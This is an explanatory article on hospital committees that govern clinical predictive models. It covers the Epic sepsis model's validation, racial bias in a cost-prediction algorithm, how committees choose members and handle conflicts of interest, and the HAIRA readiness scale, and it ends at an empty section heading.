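# Oversight committees for predictive models in health care: membership, powers and evidence of effectiveness

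## What the committees review and why hospitals set them up

A clinical predictive model is a statistical or machine-learning tool that assigns a patient a risk score or class, such as the chance of developing sepsis in the next few hours, returning to the hospital within a month or missing an appointment. An oversight committee is a standing body in a hospital or health system that reviews these models and decides, or advises, whether staff may use them and on what terms. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports from a national survey that 71% of US hospitals had a predictive model connected to their electronic health record (EHR) software in 2024. Of those hospitals, 80% had models from their EHR vendor, and about half had built some themselves.

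The committee at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, reviews models that affect clinical care, including those that predict length of stay or help managers allocate beds. It excludes models with no clear connection to care, such as one that predicts whether a patient will pay a bill, as Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) explain in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*. They also concede that the committee may miss some models because vendors embed them in larger products and do not market them as algorithms.

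### From the patient record to the bedside

Epic Systems, an electronic health record vendor, supplies its customers with the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives clinicians a score for a patient's risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days, so early treatment matters.

For example, a 70-year-old woman might arrive in the emergency department with a fever. A nurse enters her temperature, pulse and blood pressure, and the laboratory returns a blood count. Every 15 minutes, sepsis prediction software uses the latest entries in her record to compute a score from 0 to 100. If the score passes the hospital's chosen threshold, an alert appears in the EHR. A nurse or doctor then examines her and decides whether to order blood cultures, a lactate test or antibiotics. The alert adds nothing if the clinician already suspected sepsis, and the clinician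 may ignore it if the previous nine alerts were false.

The hospital designs much of this chain itself. It sets the threshold and decides who receives the alert, what that person must do and whether the alert repeats. It also has to know the model's limits. For example, Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). A committee that reviewed only the formula would miss most of what determines whether the patient benefits.

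### How to read a model's performance

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients, of whom 50 develop sepsis. It flags 140 patients, 30 of whom develop sepsis. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 840 of 950, or 88%. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 30 of 140, or 21%.

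PPV is the figure that staff who answer the alerts will notice, and it depends on how common the condition is. In a hospital where only 20 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 12 of them along with about 113 others, giving a PPV of about 10%.

All of these figures depend on the threshold, so researchers also report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

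*Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. If 200 patients each have a predicted risk of 10%, about 20 of them should have the outcome. If 40 do, the model understates the risk, even though it may still rank patients correctly by risk.

*Drift* is a change in a model's performance over time as patients, practice or data change. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) retells the well-documented case of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in the hospital after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland in 2001, its average predicted risk was 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6% and actual deaths had fallen to 2.8%. The AUC showed no systematic decline over those years, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the drift. Drift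 can also be sudden. Sepsis alerts jumped when COVID-19 arrived, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts*.

*Subgroup performance* is how well a model works for a particular group of patients. In the example above, suppose that 8 of the 50 patients with sepsis needed an interpreter and that the model flagged 3 of them. Its sensitivity would be 38% for those 8 patients and 64% for the other 42, a difference that the overall figure of 60% would not show.

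### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before any independent group had published a test. Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published one in 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They used records of 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of them.

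At the threshold Michigan used, the model alerted on 18% of all hospitalized patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%). Its PPV was 12%, so staff had to evaluate eight patients to find one case. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time, and these were the patients the alert could have helped.

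The Michigan team measured an AUC of 0.63. *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, from Fierce Healthcare, reports that Epic's own documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the university's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation, quotes Singh as saying that Epic built a model to predict sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians." The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal agencies and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis was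 not wrong under its own definition.

Epic replied that Michigan had used a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The threshold argument is weak because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but could only have lowered the sensitivity, which was already just 33%, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The tuning argument is stronger, but it also supports local validation, which means testing a model on the hospital's own patients before relying on it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside validations of the first version, so the model was useful at some hospitals and worse than chance at others, and a hospital could not know which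 applied to it without checking.

In 2022 Epic released a second version that uses a different statistical method and that hospitals can retrain on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and published the results in February 2026. It beat the first version at every site and on every measure. The table shows its performance when each site's alert threshold was set to catch 60% of cases.

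| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began before any usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A patient with a score of 30 would set off an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. The researchers left out the early cases in the last row when they calculated sensitivity, so at Michigan the alert would come in time for about 42% of all sepsis cases, not 60%. False alarms remain common, and staff would have to handle between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. An audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no group for whom the model did markedly better or worse than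 the group's sepsis rate would suggest. The study did not examine whether fewer patients died.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the first.

### The algorithm that predicted cost

In the other case, the model did its stated job well. Many US health systems use commercial models to choose patients with complex needs for programs that provide extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such model at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the program automatically. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients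 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

The developer had left race out of the model. The problem arose because the model predicted each patient's health care costs over the following year. Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, about $1,800 a year less in these data, partly because Black patients face more barriers to getting care. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore rank Black patients as healthier than they are. This model was well calibrated for cost in both groups, so a reviewer who checked only calibration would have approved it. When the researchers simulated a selection with no such gap in health between Black and White patients, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

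The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and this version reduced the bias by 84%.

News reports identified the model as Impact Pro, from Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. In an October 2019 letter to UnitedHealth's chief executive, quoted in Government Technology, two New York State regulators demanded that the company show the model was not discriminatory or stop using it. When the study came out, UnitedHealth had said that the score was only one of many pieces of information for choosing patients, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. In the study's data, doctors' decisions corrected for the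 bias only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of risk scores.

Optum kept Impact Pro on the market. The company's description of the product's risk engine lists models that predict hospital admissions and avoidable emergency visits as well as cost. It is unclear whether the commercial product ever included the version that reduced the bias by 84%.

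A committee needs to ask how well the sepsis model performs on the hospital's own patients, whereas for Impact Pro it needed to ask whether anyone should want the prediction. An industry analyst told Fierce Healthcare that Impact Pro was a rules-based system, not artificial intelligence, so a committee that reviewed only products sold as AI might never have seen it.

### Why approval elsewhere does not settle the matter

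Van Calster and colleagues write that a model that works in one place may fail in another because patients differ, measurements differ, and both change over time. The differences in measurement are the least obvious. They cite a model that read hip X-rays for fractures and had an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.52 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were matched on traits such as age and weight, and on scanner type and order priority. The model had relied heavily on signs of how the hospital handled the patient, and these may differ at another hospital.

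Even within one hospital, the variables associated with sepsis can differ between departments. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) reports that 95% of the clinical variables studied at a single hospital had a statistical association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% did in intensive care.

A weakness of local validation is that its results depend on how the hospital defines the outcome. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that the accuracy and warning time of one locally trained model varied substantially with the definition of sepsis. A committee should therefore agree on the definition before it sees the results.

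Hospitals also can't count on a regulator to have checked a model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, but a 2016 law removed administrative software and some software that advises clinicians from that definition. Many models therefore reach hospitals without federal review. Michael Pencina, who co-chairs Duke's oversight committee, called this period a "Wild West" in Duke AI Health's *Building Better Guardrails for Algorithmic Medicine*, which lists the Michigan sepsis findings among the examples that raised concern. Some committees defer to the FDA when it has approved a device. UW Health's committee need not review a model inside such a device if the hospital cannot modify it and its performance is already well known.

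### How the committee differs from other hospital committees

Hospitals already had several bodies that review new things, and a proposal for a sepsis model could plausibly go to any of them.

The research ethics board, which Americans call the institutional review board, decides whether a study involving people may go ahead and what protections the participants need. At UW Health, it oversees models that staff use for research, while the oversight committee handles those that the health system installs to improve care. The two bodies work together so that every model falls under one or the other. If the hospital wants to adopt a model that researchers have tested, the oversight committee has to decide separately whether to allow it, even if the ethics board approved the study.

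A hospital's pharmacy and therapeutics committee decides which drugs the hospital will stock and who may prescribe them. It might choose the antibiotics for a sepsis protocol, but it would not evaluate the score that triggers the protocol. It is a fair precedent for the oversight committee because it also makes local decisions about products that others have tested. The comparison is limited, however, because a drug has the same composition in every hospital, whereas the second Epic model had been retrained separately at each of the four sites in the 2026 study.

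The clinical decision support committee is the most similar to an oversight committee and the most likely to be confused with it. It decides which alerts, reminders and standard sets of orders appear in the EHR, who sees them and how often. Most of these follow explicit rules, such as a warning when a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy, and a pharmacist or doctor can check such a rule by reading it. To check a predictive model, someone has to run it on patient data and compare the scores with what happened. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 66% of hospitals with predictive models held a dedicated committee or task force accountable for evaluating them and 56% held the clinical decision support committee accountable, so many hospitals must involve both. For a sepsis alert, the oversight committee could decide whether the model is accurate enough for the hospital's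 patients, and at what threshold, while the decision support committee decides whether the alert interrupts a doctor or goes to a nurse's worklist.

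## Who should sit on the committee

No single profession has the expertise to anticipate all the ways a predictive model can fail. Hasan and Sendak, in *Organizational Governance of AI*, a training course from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, list six kinds of expertise that a committee needs: clinical, technical, social, informatics, operational, and regulatory and legal. The social experts study how staff work with software in practice. Many hospitals lack some of this expertise. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, cite a study of large health systems in which most predictive analytics programs involved data scientists and physicians, only half involved informatics and IT experts, and few involved leaders from clinical operations.

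### What each member can catch

The committee should include physicians and nurses who will answer the alerts, because they can predict what staff will do with them. When a statistician reports that a sepsis model has a PPV of 12%, a nurse can say whether anyone on the ward will still respond after a month in which seven alerts out of eight were false. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, by Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, reports on focus groups held in 2025 with 19 clinicians, developers, administrators and patient advocates at the Texas Medical Center in Houston, where Epic's sepsis model came up as a failed deployment. The researchers conclude that poor validation tires staff with alarms and also makes them trust later tools less. Nurses need a seat of their own because the extra work often falls to them. When Duke redesigned work around one of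 its models, a rapid response nurse told interviewers that the result was "a totally new job title." This nurse welcomed the change, but a committee of physicians could easily approve one like it without asking who would do the job.

Data scientists and statisticians can tell when a result is suspiciously good. Hasan and Sendak describe a Duke model for predicting sepsis in children. On 6,545 past hospital visits from after the training period, it had an AUC of 0.86 and a PPV of 61% at a sensitivity of 50%. Most committees would be pleased with those figures. The team then ran a silent trial, in which the model runs on live data but clinicians don't see its output. They expected two alarms a day and got 30, from about 24 visits a day, and the model flagged almost every child in the emergency department within an hour of arrival.

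The cause was label leakage, meaning that the historical data contained clues to the outcome that would not exist at the time of prediction. When the team removed one processing step and retrained the model, the AUC on the original test data fell only from 0.82 to 0.78, but the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity fell from 0.48 to 0.01. A clinician would have noticed 30 alarms a day, but perhaps only after the model went live. A data scientist knows to ask for the silent trial first, and that an alert for a rare condition can be useless even if the model has a respectable AUC.

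Informatics specialists know how information gets into the record and under what name. One blood test may appear under several names, especially if the laboratory has changed its equipment. An analyst who is new to the hospital might pick one entry for creatinine, a test of kidney function, and miss the rest. For the children's sepsis model, Duke's team used 181 "groupers" (lists that gather such entries under one heading) and ran 389 checks on the data.

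IT staff are also the most likely to find a model that nobody submitted for review because it came inside a larger product. An analyst who reads the notes for an EHR upgrade may be the first person in the hospital to learn that the upgrade contains a new risk score. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, advises hospitals to ask vendors to disclose such updates (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, March 2026).

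An ethicist can question a use of the model that everyone else takes for granted. Duke's innovation institute has built models that predict whether a patient will die in the hospital or within 30 days. Suppose a hospital adopts such a model to remind doctors to ask patients about their wishes for care near the end of life. Even if the score is accurate and doctors find it helpful, an ethicist would want to know whether the intensive care team can see it too, whether they may use it when beds run short, and whether anyone tells the patient. Clinicians can't decide that last question for patients. In the Texas focus groups, clinicians and patient advocates disagreed about whether to notify patients when AI plays a part in their care.

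Lawyers notice legal duties that don't depend on whether a model works. According to Ulizio and colleagues, a new Texas law requires health care workers to disclose any use of AI for diagnosis. A committee in Houston could approve an accurate diagnostic model and still put the hospital in breach of that law because nobody had written the notice. Lawyers also tend to notice the hospital's own legal risk. *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a survey in Romania, found that legal professionals there placed more responsibility on institutions than dental professionals did.

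A privacy officer reads the contract to learn where patient records go, how long the vendor keeps them and whether it may use them to build other products. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* argues that privacy officers must also understand the known attacks on privacy-protecting software, because a system can comply with the law and still leave patients exposed.

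Quality and safety staff read the hospital's incident reports, where a model's failures can look like human error. If a sepsis score stays low for six hours while a patient gets worse, the report may describe a delay in giving antibiotics without mentioning the score. Joyce and colleagues point out that patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but most don't know a model was involved. At Duke, anyone reporting an incident can flag it as involving AI, and a clinical reviewer from the governance program then joins the investigation.

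Operations managers know when the work around a model has changed. One UW Health hospital used a model to predict busy days in the emergency department so that it could call in an extra physician. Liao and colleagues explain that patient numbers then rose, and the hospital increased its daily staffing and ended the call-in shift. If the model had kept predicting busy days accurately, a statistician monitoring its accuracy would have had no reason to question its continued use.

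Someone from finance can ask who pays for the staff time. If a sepsis model produces 30 alerts for each case it catches in advance, which is within the range for the second version of Epic's model, and each alert takes a nurse ten minutes, each case caught takes five hours of nursing time. That may be worthwhile, but a hospital that hasn't budgeted for it will take those hours from other patients. Hasan and Sendak leave budget and cost-effectiveness to the department that wants the model, so the finance member need not attend every meeting.

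### The equity seat

Hospitals are more likely to consider an equity specialist unnecessary than any other member, because their data scientists already compare the model's accuracy across groups. *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024) gives some evidence of what that comparison leaves out. Its researchers interviewed 17 people, most of them heads of informatics, data or AI, at 13 US academic medical centers between October 2022 and January 2023. The interviewers asked about equity last to see who would raise it unprompted.

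People from nine of the 13 centers expressed some concern about bias or equity, but only four centers made it a priority in governing models, generally because of one person's interest or dedication. The priority may lapse when that person leaves, which is an argument for a permanent committee seat with a written duty to address bias and equity. The study is small, leaves out community hospitals, and relies on interviews from about four years ago. Nurses or lawyers at the same centers might have given different answers.

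Most of the interviewees who discussed equity treated it as a property of the model, such as whether the training data were representative or whether the model worked equally well for each racial group. But one focused on how a model would be used. This person's center was considering a model that predicts which patients will miss an appointment, so that clinics could book a second patient into the same slot. The reviewers were worried less by the variables for race and religion than by who misses appointments, a group that included people who use wheelchairs and people with no transportation. The interviewee said these patients were "the worst people to get double-booked" if they did arrive.

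A statistical check can miss harm that comes from how a clinic uses a model's predictions, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a clinic double-books any patient whose predicted chance of missing the visit is 40% or more. Of 100 patients who depend on wheelchair transport, 40 miss their visits, and the model gives each a risk of 40%. Of 100 patients who drive, 10 miss their visits, and the model gives each a risk of 10%. The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups. Yet the clinic double-books every patient in the wheelchair group and none of the drivers, so the 60 wheelchair patients who make the trip have to share their appointments. The clinic could instead use the same predictions to send a van.

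Accuracy within groups still matters, and another center in the study combined the two approaches. Its data scientists looked for inputs that can stand in for race, such as zip code. When a model performed worse for one group, they worked with the health equity office to find out whether the gap reflected a real difference in health or a difference in the care those patients had received.

### Three rosters compared

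UW Health began with a separate working group for each model. These groups were quick and knew their subject, but nobody had an overview of all the models or could hold them to the same standard. The health system therefore created a central committee that receives every proposal and sets up a subcommittee for each model it takes on. The subcommittee reviews the model in detail, reports to the committee, and keeps meeting after the model goes into use.

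Duke's Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight committee divides its work among subcommittees for regulation, for evaluation, and for implementation and monitoring. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* listed 14 people in May 2025. Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* describes a larger group in which only some members vote.

| | UW Health (2022) | Duke (May 2025) | Michigan Medicine |
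|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Central committee, with a subcommittee for each model | Committee with three standing subcommittees | One committee with core members, non-voting members and guests |
| Size | Published by role | 14 | 23 core members and about as many others |
| Nurses | Yes | Chief nursing information officer and a nursing professor | Nursing informatics has a vote |
| Data science | Yes | Technical co-chair and the evaluation subcommittee | A data science lead |
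| Ethics and equity | Law professor, staff from the diversity and equity office, contact with bioethicists | The nursing professor is also a health equity scholar | Ethics has a vote |
| Lawyers | The law professor | University counsel co-leads the regulatory subcommittee | Invited as needed |

All three committees draw heavily on people who run clinical software. Four of Michigan's nine voting units are informatics groups, and at least four of Duke's 14 members held senior informatics posts. Many of these people are also physicians or nurses, which helps them communicate with both clinicians and technical staff, but they may not be on shift when the model's alerts go off. A hospital that copies one of these rosters should add a doctor or nurse from the unit that will use the model. None of the three committees gives a voting seat to a patient, a gap the next section discusses.

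Both rosters may be out of date. In June 2024, UW Health created the post of physician administrative director of clinical AI and appointed Brian Patterson, an emergency physician who had helped to write the 2022 account of the committee. It is unclear whether the committee's membership has also changed. At Duke, the committee still kept a registry and reviewed models at set checkpoints in July 2026, according to Duke Health. Eric Poon, its clinical co-chair in 2025, was still a chair early in 2026. The technical co-chair in 2025 was Michael Pencina, then vice dean for data science. Duke Today's *How Duke Is Organizing AI Efforts Across the Institution* (2026) lists Christopher Lindsell as vice dean for data science and AI in November, so the committee may have a new technical co-chair.

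Duke also pays people to do the work between meetings. By January 2026 its governance program had a director, an operations director, evaluation staff and a specialist in AI ethics. A committee of busy executives that meets for 90 minutes a month, as Michigan's does, can't validate a model itself.

### How large, how permanent and who leads

A large committee includes more points of view, but it is harder to assemble all its members. Under Michigan's rules, for example, approval requires a unanimous vote of the voting members present, so the ethics member alone can stop a model. But only six of the nine voting units need to be present, so the committee can also approve a model when both ethics and nursing are absent. A hospital that considers a point of view essential should require the member who represents it, or a deputy, to be present for the vote.

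Bryan Health, a health system in Nebraska, keeps the central group small. Leaders from five groups (clinical, IT and security, legal and compliance, quality, and data analytics) look at each proposal and decide whether it needs a full review. If it does, each group works through its own list of 12 questions, and the leaders combine the answers into one account of the risks. Joyce and colleagues, who describe the arrangement, do not report how many proposals skip the full review. That number matters because if the leaders wrongly exempt a proposal, nobody asks any of the 60 questions about it.

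A small core with invited experts is probably the better choice for most hospitals. The core would include a practicing clinician, a statistician or data scientist, an informatics specialist, a safety officer and someone with a written responsibility for ethics and equity. These members see every model, so they learn to compare models and remember what went wrong last time. They would add an emergency physician, a ward nurse and an infectious disease specialist for a sepsis model, and a clinic manager for a scheduling model. Lawyers and privacy officers can review most proposals on paper, provided that they see all of them, because the core members will miss legal problems that only a lawyer would spot.

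*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* proposes that members pass a test of AI competence before approving anything. Some training makes sense, since a member who can't tell sensitivity from positive predictive value can't question a vendor. But a demanding test could do harm if it discouraged ward nurses from serving.

In 2025, two people with different expertise shared the chair at Duke. Poon, a primary care physician, was responsible for running the EHR and other clinical systems, and Pencina, a biostatistician, for assessing how well models perform. At Yale New Haven Health, the chair is Lee Schwamm, the chief digital health officer, according to HealthLeaders. Executives in such posts have the authority to get things done, but part of their job is to bring in new technology, and a chair who is held accountable for slow adoption has a reason to hurry. A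 hospital that wants more distance from that pressure could ask its chief medical officer or head of quality to share the chair.

### Members who built or bought the model

The people who know a model best are often the ones who built it or argued for buying it. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to keep them apart from the reviewers. In their scheme, a deployment team puts the model into use and runs it. This team includes a "business owner," who knows the clinical work that the model will affect, and a "technology owner," who knows the model. A vendor model also needs a technology owner inside the hospital, and some health systems appoint someone from IT. The deployment team gathers the evidence and drafts the plans for managing risk, and a separate governance team reviews both and reports to the full committee. Some hospitals add governance staff to the deployment team, but Joyce and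 colleagues recommend that the two teams share no members if possible.

The advice is based on health systems' experience rather than a comparison of outcomes, but the reasoning is sound. A team that has spent a year on a model has made dozens of choices about definitions, exclusions and thresholds, and will find them all reasonable. The children's sepsis model at Duke looked excellent on its builders' own historical data.

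Actual committees are less strict. Yale New Haven's includes experts who develop and implement AI tools. At UW Health, Patterson oversees how the health system evaluates its algorithms, and his research team developed a model that identifies older emergency patients at high risk of falls. In 2022, the applications the committee oversaw included screening for falls. None of this suggests that anyone acted improperly. Few people in any hospital can review a model, and a rule that excluded everyone who had ever built one would leave some committees without a qualified reviewer.

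A committee can use the knowledge of a model's builder and still protect its decision from the builder's conflict of interest. The builder presents the evidence and answers questions, then leaves before the discussion and does not vote. Someone from outside the builder's team repeats the main tests, and the minutes record who stepped out and why. Michigan requires a unanimous vote, but this is only a partial safeguard because it stops a builder from pushing through a favorite model but would still let the builder block a competing one.

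The same rule should apply to the executive who chose the vendor, whose stake is easier to overlook. At a hospital that Duke's innovation institute advised, one operations leader wanted to know why colleagues had picked a product when three or four others were available: "Did you look at all the different tools?" The executive should have to answer that question but should not be the one who judges the answer.

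Ethicists can have conflicts of interest too. Participants in the Texas focus groups felt that discussion of ethics was missing while developers were designing their tools, and suggested putting bioethicists on development teams. That could prevent problems that a committee would find too late. But an ethicist who helped to shape a model would be reviewing their own work, so a colleague should take the committee seat when that model comes up for review.

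### Whether a mixed membership changes decisions

There is very little evidence on who should sit on these committees. Nobody appears to have given the same models to a narrow committee and a broad one and compared the results, although the experiment would not be hard to run. In *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, members of research ethics committees in Tanzania said that having priests, social workers, nurses and scientists together improved their decisions. However, they were describing their own committees, which review research rather than hospital software.

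The Romanian survey shows that lawyers and dentists hold different views of who is responsible, but it does not show that adding a lawyer to a committee would change a vote. The US interview study comes closest to showing that membership affects decisions. If a center's attention to equity usually depended on one person, it probably matters who is there. But the researchers did not follow any decisions, so they can't tell whether those four centers rejected or altered more models than the other nine.

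The remaining evidence is a set of cases in which people with one kind of expertise found a problem that people with another had missed or would have missed. These cases are good reasons for a hospital to have access to each kind of expertise, but they don't show that every kind must be represented at every meeting, or that a committee of 20 makes better decisions than a committee of six.

### Hospitals without data scientists

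Even the academic centers in the interview study found the work expensive. One interviewee's program took about half of a statistician's time, plus some of the interviewee's and a faculty member's. The same interviewee had heard a community hospital describe using its EHR vendor's tools "straight out of the box" and found it "a little bit scary." Another said smaller hospitals usually just take the vendor's package. Even a small hospital can find a nurse, a lawyer and a safety officer for its committee, but it has to borrow or hire a statistician.

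If the hospital belongs to a larger system, it can use that system's committee. But the system may test a model on all its patients together, which could hide poor performance at a small rural site. Epic's second sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds at different health systems, and hospitals within one system may differ too. The hospital should ask for results on its own patients and send a clinician to the meeting where the committee discusses them. It also needs a named person on site who is accountable for the model.

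Independent hospitals can share the work with others. Joyce and colleagues list several networks, including Epic's user groups, the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Network and the Health AI Partnership, to which Duke belongs. Most of these share lessons but do not review models for their members. The partnership also offers practical help. At one site, the Duke team interviewed 12 staff members and traced how an algorithm had moved through the organization. The team found no regular way to decide whether a model was ready for use, and a clinician described having no plan for a fall in performance: "Performance dropped by 5%. What should we do?" The team then helped to design a review process.

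The American College of Radiology runs a registry for certain imaging tools. It automatically collects results from participating organizations and reports to each one on the performance of its own tools. A similar registry for sepsis or readmission models would give small hospitals much of the monitoring they lack.

The remaining choice is to pay for a review. Hussein and colleagues accept that hospitals without their own experts may need outside companies, but warn that for-profit firms bring conflicts of interest. A company that sells or installs predictive models should not judge them. A biostatistician hired by the day from a nearby university has less at stake. For specialized tools, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* suggests working with medical specialty societies.

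Hospitals can do some checks without a statistician. One interviewee in the 2024 study suggested that they review a sample of cases in which staff used a model, see whether it led to the intended result, and survey the clinicians. A safety officer and a nurse could do that in a few afternoons. This would miss patients whom the model failed to flag, so someone should also check the records of recent sepsis cases to see how many had set off an alert.

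### The HAIRA levels

Most advice on governing models requires staff that only large academic centers have. To give other hospitals a realistic target, Hussein and colleagues reviewed frameworks published between 2019 and 2024 and turned the frameworks' recommendations into a five-level scale, the Healthcare AI Governance Readiness Assessment (HAIRA).

| Level | Who oversees models | What the hospital has | Intended for |
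|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Existing leaders, with no committee | Basic IT and the vendor's support | Organizations starting to explore AI |
| 2. Defined | A basic committee of clinical and IT staff | An IT department, clinical informatics and a quality team | Any organization with AI in use, as a minimum |
| 3. Established | A multidisciplinary committee with defined roles | A data science team and a central store of data | Community and regional health systems |
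| 4. Advanced | An executive AI officer and specialized subcommittees | AI researchers and an AI ethics committee | Major academic centers |
| 5. Leading | A center that influences standards elsewhere | Leading research teams and a governance institute | A few top academic systems |

A hospital scores itself in seven areas: organizational structure, defining the problem, judging outside products, developing models, validating them locally, deploying them, and monitoring them. Its overall level is that of its weakest area. To reach level 3, it must have a named decision-making body, documented local validation that includes checks on subgroups, and live monitoring with a way to report incidents. A hospital with an excellent committee but no monitoring stays at level 2. A single department can also score itself, so a radiology department might be at level 4 in a hospital at level 2.

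The weakest-area rule is the most useful part because it prevents a hospital from making up for a missing safeguard with an impressive list of members. The scale is less clear about the minimum: the summary of the levels calls level 2 the "ideal minimum" for a system with AI in use, but a worked example uses the words "production deployment" for level 3. The difference matters to a small hospital because a level 2 committee needs only clinical and IT members, while level 3 requires a data science team. The safer reading is that a hospital should have the three safeguards of level 3 before it relies on a model that can affect treatment, even if it has to borrow the data scientists.

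Hussein and colleagues derived the levels from published recommendations and did not test them in hospitals. They have not shown that two people would give the same hospital the same score, or that patients are safer at level 4 than at level 2. They acknowledge that there is little evidence that any such framework improves results, and call for randomized trials. Until someone runs one, a hospital can use HAIRA as a checklist to find its weakest area, but shouldn't present its level to a board or an insurer as a measure of safety.

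## How patients take part in the review

The oversight committees at UW Health, Duke and Michigan Medicine have no voting patient member, which is normal. Mello, Nag and colleagues write in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* (2026), an editorial in BMJ Digital Health and AI, that US health care organizations largely exclude patients from AI governance, which clinicians, data scientists and ethicists dominate. Published advice often leaves patients out too. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) recommends a committee of clinical leaders and staff from data science, IT, legal, data governance and security, and describes such a mix as standard in most health systems. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) adds finance to this list but not patients.

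Nobody appears to have counted how many hospital committees include a patient. The nearest evidence comes from *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* (Idnay, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of leaders of 36 US research institutions, 21 of whom also answered for an affiliated hospital. Senior leaders took part in decisions at 94% of the institutions, while patients and community representatives took part far less often. Patients had no part in decisions at the eight institutions that did not report a formal committee. The survey covered generative AI, which produces text or images, so it is only a rough guide to who reviews predictive models such as sepsis scores.

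Patients can help to shape a model's purpose and design, or help to oversee it once it is in use, a distinction made in *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (2026). Most guidance deals with design. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, recommends that developers ask patients which outcomes matter to them and build models to improve those outcomes, though it concedes that involving patients this early is very challenging. A hospital that buys a vendor's model is too late to involve patients in its design, but its patients can still object to what the model predicts, as they might have done with Impact Pro, which ranked people by cost.

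*From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* argues that inviting patients to take part in oversight leaves their role "consultative rather than consequential" unless someone in the hospital has the duty to receive what they say and act on it. Whether anyone has that duty is a useful test of any arrangement, because most make it easy to listen to patients and then do nothing.

### Four ways to involve patients

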